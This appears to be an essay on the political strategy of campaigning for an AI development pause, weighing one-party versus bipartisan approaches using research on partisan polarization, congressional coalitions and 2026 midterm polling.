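In the late 1990s, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun, and the parties differed by only a few points. By 2008, they differed by more than 30 points. About three-quarters of Democrats thought the effects had begun, but only about four in ten Republicans did, according to *A Widening Gap* (Dunlap and McCright, 2008).

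Politicians began to divide over climate change before most voters did. In 1988 George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect, and four years later the Senate approved the United Nations climate convention without recorded opposition. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol, which set limits on rich countries' emissions, and Vice President Al Gore became its best-known American supporter. Republican leaders increasingly opposed such limits, and their voters grew more doubtful about the danger itself.

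Republicans may also have been reacting against Democrats on climate change. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that news coverage of the issue featured Democratic politicians more often than Republican ones, and that changes in Republican voters' skepticism tended to come after Democrats' messages. Voters can use signals from a party or its leaders (elite cues) to decide what to oppose as well as what to support. If they respond the same way on AI, Sanders could turn some Republicans against a pause just by being its best-known supporter.

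But climate change is a weaker argument for staying out of party politics than it appears. In July 1997, before the public divided over the issue, senators of both parties voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that limited rich countries' emissions without also committing developing countries such as China to limits. Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history without Republican votes in 2022, when the public was deeply divided.

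### What party labels do to opinion

No published experiment seems to have labeled the same AI pause as a Democratic, Republican or joint proposal. The best evidence therefore comes from studies of party labels on other policies and of AI messages without party labels.

Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003) describes one of the best-known experiments on party labels. He showed students either a generous or a strict welfare program. Without labels, liberals preferred the generous program and conservatives the strict one. When he told them which party supported the program, they mostly followed their own party, and the program's contents made little difference.

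*Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2019) used the fact that Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on many issues. The researchers told some people that he supported the liberal position and others that he supported the conservative one. Many Republicans followed him either way, especially strong partisans and people who knew little about politics.

Arguments still matter when a leader disagrees with them. *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging* (Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, 2023) tested 48 messages on 24 policies with more than 4,000 Americans. Some participants also learned that Trump or Joe Biden opposed the position in the message. The leaders' views changed people's opinions, but the messages were about as persuasive either way. A Republican who hears both Trump's opposition and a good case for a pause may therefore end up with roughly the same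 opinion she started with.

In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, published in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Some read a fictitious political statement, with no party label, about the economic effects of automation and AI. The statement was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The pessimistic version, which promised to protect workers, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points.

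The optimistic and balanced statements made people about three points less willing to sign a petition. About 43% of participants said they would sign, but only around 3% did. People with positive views of AI responded more to the pessimistic statement and those with negative views to the optimistic one, so the messages brought opinions closer together. This suggests political argument about AI doesn't have to polarize voters. But the statements were about jobs, not extinction, and naming a party might have changed the result.

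### How often both parties support major laws

Congress still passes most laws with votes from both parties. In *Non-Party Government* (2019), James Curry and Frances Lee examined votes on all laws from 1973 to 2016, and on the subset that scholars consider landmarks. The parties moved far apart over those years, but the coalitions behind new laws remained nearly as bipartisan as in the 1970s.

*The Limits of Party* (2020) tracked the priorities that majority parties in Congress had announced since 1985 and found that the majorities failed on roughly half of them. When a majority succeeded, it usually had the support of most minority-party members in at least one chamber and of at least one of the minority party's top leaders. Parties had not become better at passing their programs as they grew more united.

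These findings are a good reason to look for Republican votes, but they don't show that campaigners can get them. Any bill that passed had enough support, so a bipartisan record among successful bills is weak evidence about a demand that one party rejects from the start. A campaign could work for years to keep a pause acceptable to both parties and still find that neither wants it.

The best-known laws passed by one party also give little reason to expect that one party could pass a pause alone. Democrats had 60 Senate votes for the main health care bill in December 2009. Republicans passed Trump's tax cuts in 2017, and Democrats passed the climate law in 2022, through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Democrats won't have 60 seats in 2027, and reconciliation is of little use for a pause.

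### Captured voters

Joining a party can also weaken a group's influence over it. Paul Frymer's *Uneasy Alliances* (1999) calls this electoral capture. A captured group votes overwhelmingly for one party while the other makes little effort to win it over, so the leaders of its own party can take it for granted.

Frymer's main example is Black Americans, who were loyal to the Republicans after the Civil War and later to the Democrats. He argues that in both periods party leaders feared that appealing to Black voters would drive away white swing voters. Loyalty therefore brought Black voters less influence than one would expect from the number of votes they cast.

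Pause campaigners inside a Democratic majority could face the same problem on a much smaller scale. If Republicans opposed a pause on the grounds that it would help China, campaigners could hardly make a credible threat to vote Republican. They could threaten to stay home, but that would reduce the Democratic margin by only one vote per person, while switching parties would reduce it by two. Democratic leaders might also fear that supporting a pause would lose them seats in Kansas or Texas.

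Democrats could instead offer campaigners other AI laws. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht argues that most regulation prompted by broad public concern about AI does little about frontier risk. A group that cares about jobs has no particular reason to support a rule on frontier models when it could have a bill about jobs. Democrats could pass that bill and call it a victory over the AI industry without restricting frontier training.

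Leicht sees a similar problem in an existing alliance. The draft bill that Trahan and Obernolte presented in June would have put the strongest state rules on frontier AI into federal law in return for overriding many other state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group linked to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked the bill for overriding state laws but didn't mention its safety rules. Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks the group's alliance with unions, populists and child-safety advocates left it little room to bargain, because most of those allies would never accept that trade. The Democratic Party includes many of the same groups.

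### When movements become lasting partners

Daniel Schlozman's *When Movements Anchor Parties* (2015) shows that some movements have gained lasting influence over a party, as organized labor did with the Democrats from the 1930s and the Christian right did with the Republicans from the late 1970s. The Populists of the 1890s and the anti-Vietnam War movement did not.

In Schlozman's account, a successful movement offers a party money, votes and networks that it can't easily get elsewhere. Party leaders also have to believe that the alliance will help them win a majority without driving away too many existing supporters. The movement usually has to restrain its radicals in return.

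Pause campaigns could meet the condition on money most easily. Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become rich when their employers go public, and some of them care deeply about safety. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts 11 candidates opposed in 2026 by Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, two super PACs skeptical of the industry, and all 11 lost. But it was a landslide year, so some of them may have lost anyway, and Guardrails Alliance doesn't ask for a pause.

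Votes and networks are harder for pause campaigners to supply. Labor had members in factories across the country and the Christian right had churches, while PauseAI has a few hundred people who will march. An alliance could also require an unusually large concession. Unions could give up some demands and still win higher wages, but the radical demand that a party would want pause campaigners to drop may be the pause itself.

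Even movements with lasting ties to a party can wait a long time for what they want most. Congress restricted unions with the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, overriding President Truman's veto, and no Democratic majority has repealed it. Jerry Falwell founded the Moral Majority, a leading Christian right group, in 1979, and the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion 43 years later, in 2022.

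### Have the midterms polarized either demand?

Democrats and Republicans could polarize over AI regulation while their leaders agreed that development should continue. That would be bad for pause campaigns, because Republicans might learn to treat warnings about AI as Democratic propaganda, and neither party would be working for a pause.

The midterms made Democrats more hostile to the industry in public. Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), which summarizes a Politico investigation, reports that no Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned data centers between 2020 and 2024, while 659 did in this election cycle. An analysis quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026) found that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races were running advertisements against technology companies or data centers. Ynet attributes the safety camp's success to turning an abstract fear of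 extinction into concerns about jobs, children and local construction.

Ted Lieu has also criticized weak AI regulation in partisan terms. After the election, he accused Trump and Republicans in Congress of deliberately letting the industry operate unchecked and promised hearings and votes on reasonable safeguards, according to Gândul's *Democrații iau în considerare să limiteze dezvoltarea accelerată a superinteligenței*. A serious accident could intensify this conflict. Leicht says in *The Political Economy of AI* that Democrats could easily blame AI's harms on the administration's light regulation and its closeness to technology companies.

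Voters and legislators haven't divided neatly along party lines on AI. In June 2026, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release (Star-Telegram, *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*). *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found lawmakers divided within both parties, and *AIPolitics 18* (Saunders, 2026) also describes AI as an issue that splits each party.

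Some Democrats also have reason to doubt that a stronger position would help them. Adam Kovacevich, a technology lobbyist, argues that the party's candidates for governor who didn't support data center bans did better than those who did, according to The Blaze's *Don’t be fooled by Bernie Sanders — tech won the midterms* (2026). He has an interest in that conclusion, and the comparison may partly reflect where those candidates ran. But his argument could make ambitious Democrats more cautious.

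There is much less evidence that the midterms polarized the parties over a pause. At least 22 elected leaders, mostly Democrats, called for AI legislation within a day of Coxon's resignation, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026). One of them, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut, accused companies of racing to build a "death machine" but wanted a system "that allows the research to continue". Republicans have little reason to campaign against a Democratic pause while most prominent Democrats oppose one too.

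A pause would probably polarize Congress faster than audits or incident reports would. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) draws on a survey of 129 state legislators and four case studies of AI regulation in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Legislators often worked together when they could rely on nonpartisan experts and neither party owned the issue. Cooperation became harder as AI became tied to subjects the parties already fought over, lobbying became better organized, and legislators considered stronger measures.

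Sanders's bill has several of these features, including a powerful new department and a sponsor who connects AI to billionaires. But the study is limited, because only about 2% of the legislators invited took the survey, and the case studies covered laws that had passed, so they leave out bills killed by early partisan fights.

### Time, repeal and Trump's influence

The choice between one party and two depends heavily on when a pause would be needed. Suppose one party could pass a pause with probability *p*, but the next president would end it after one term. A pause with support from both parties would last, but its chance of passing is only *b*. Let *q* be the chance that the pause is needed during that first term. If both laws would start at the same time, the one-party pause is the better bet when

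*p* × *q* > *b*

If *p* is 30% and *b* is 10%, *q* must be more than one in three. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who expect superintelligence soon may prefer a partisan law. Herd thinks careful forecasts put much of the probability of superintelligence arriving in the presidential term from 2029 to 2033. Someone who expects superintelligence in the 2040s has more reason to build a coalition that can survive several elections.

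Under the formula, a temporary pause counts as a success if it covers the dangerous years, which may be too generous. Companies could resume when the law expired and build the same system a few years later. The delay's effect on safety would depend on what researchers and diplomats did during it. If companies used the delay to improve their chips and methods, they might then advance faster than before.

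People who favor staying out of party politics also tend to assume that Republican voters would follow Trump against a pause. He has changed their views substantially before. In a 2013 *Washington Post*–ABC News poll, 22% of Republicans supported missile strikes on Syria, which Obama was considering. After Trump ordered strikes in 2017, 86% did. But some supporters booed him in 2021 when he told them to get vaccinated against Covid, so they don't all follow him on every issue.

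Republican voters have resisted Trump more on AI regulation than on the AI race with China. The June poll found that most of them favored formal review, weeks after he had asked companies to submit models voluntarily. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI plan, told Politico's *Poll* (2026) that Republican voters "by and large" didn't accept that no regulation was best. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that they would oppose Republican candidates who wanted to speed AI up. The institute campaigns against preemption, so it has an interest in that result.

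A pause is a harder test because people must weigh the danger of AI against the fear of falling behind. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that 63% of Americans in a September 2026 Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down if it meant losing ground to other countries. Many Trump voters prioritized keeping the lead. The poll can't show whether they were following Trump or already agreed with him.

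Opinion may also change with the presidency. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively in 2025. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a daily survey, found that Republican support moved ahead of Democratic support from December 2024, just after Trump's election. Its author suggests that people may be more comfortable with a powerful technology when their own party governs. If so, Republicans could become more worried about AI under a Democratic president in 2029 and still distrust the department that president created to control it.

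Trump could do more than a Democrat to make a pause bipartisan. Barber and Pope's experiment suggests that many Republicans would support a mutual halt if he negotiated it with Xi, even if they would have rejected the same terms from Sanders. Democrats would then have to decide whether to vote for a treaty that Trump negotiated.
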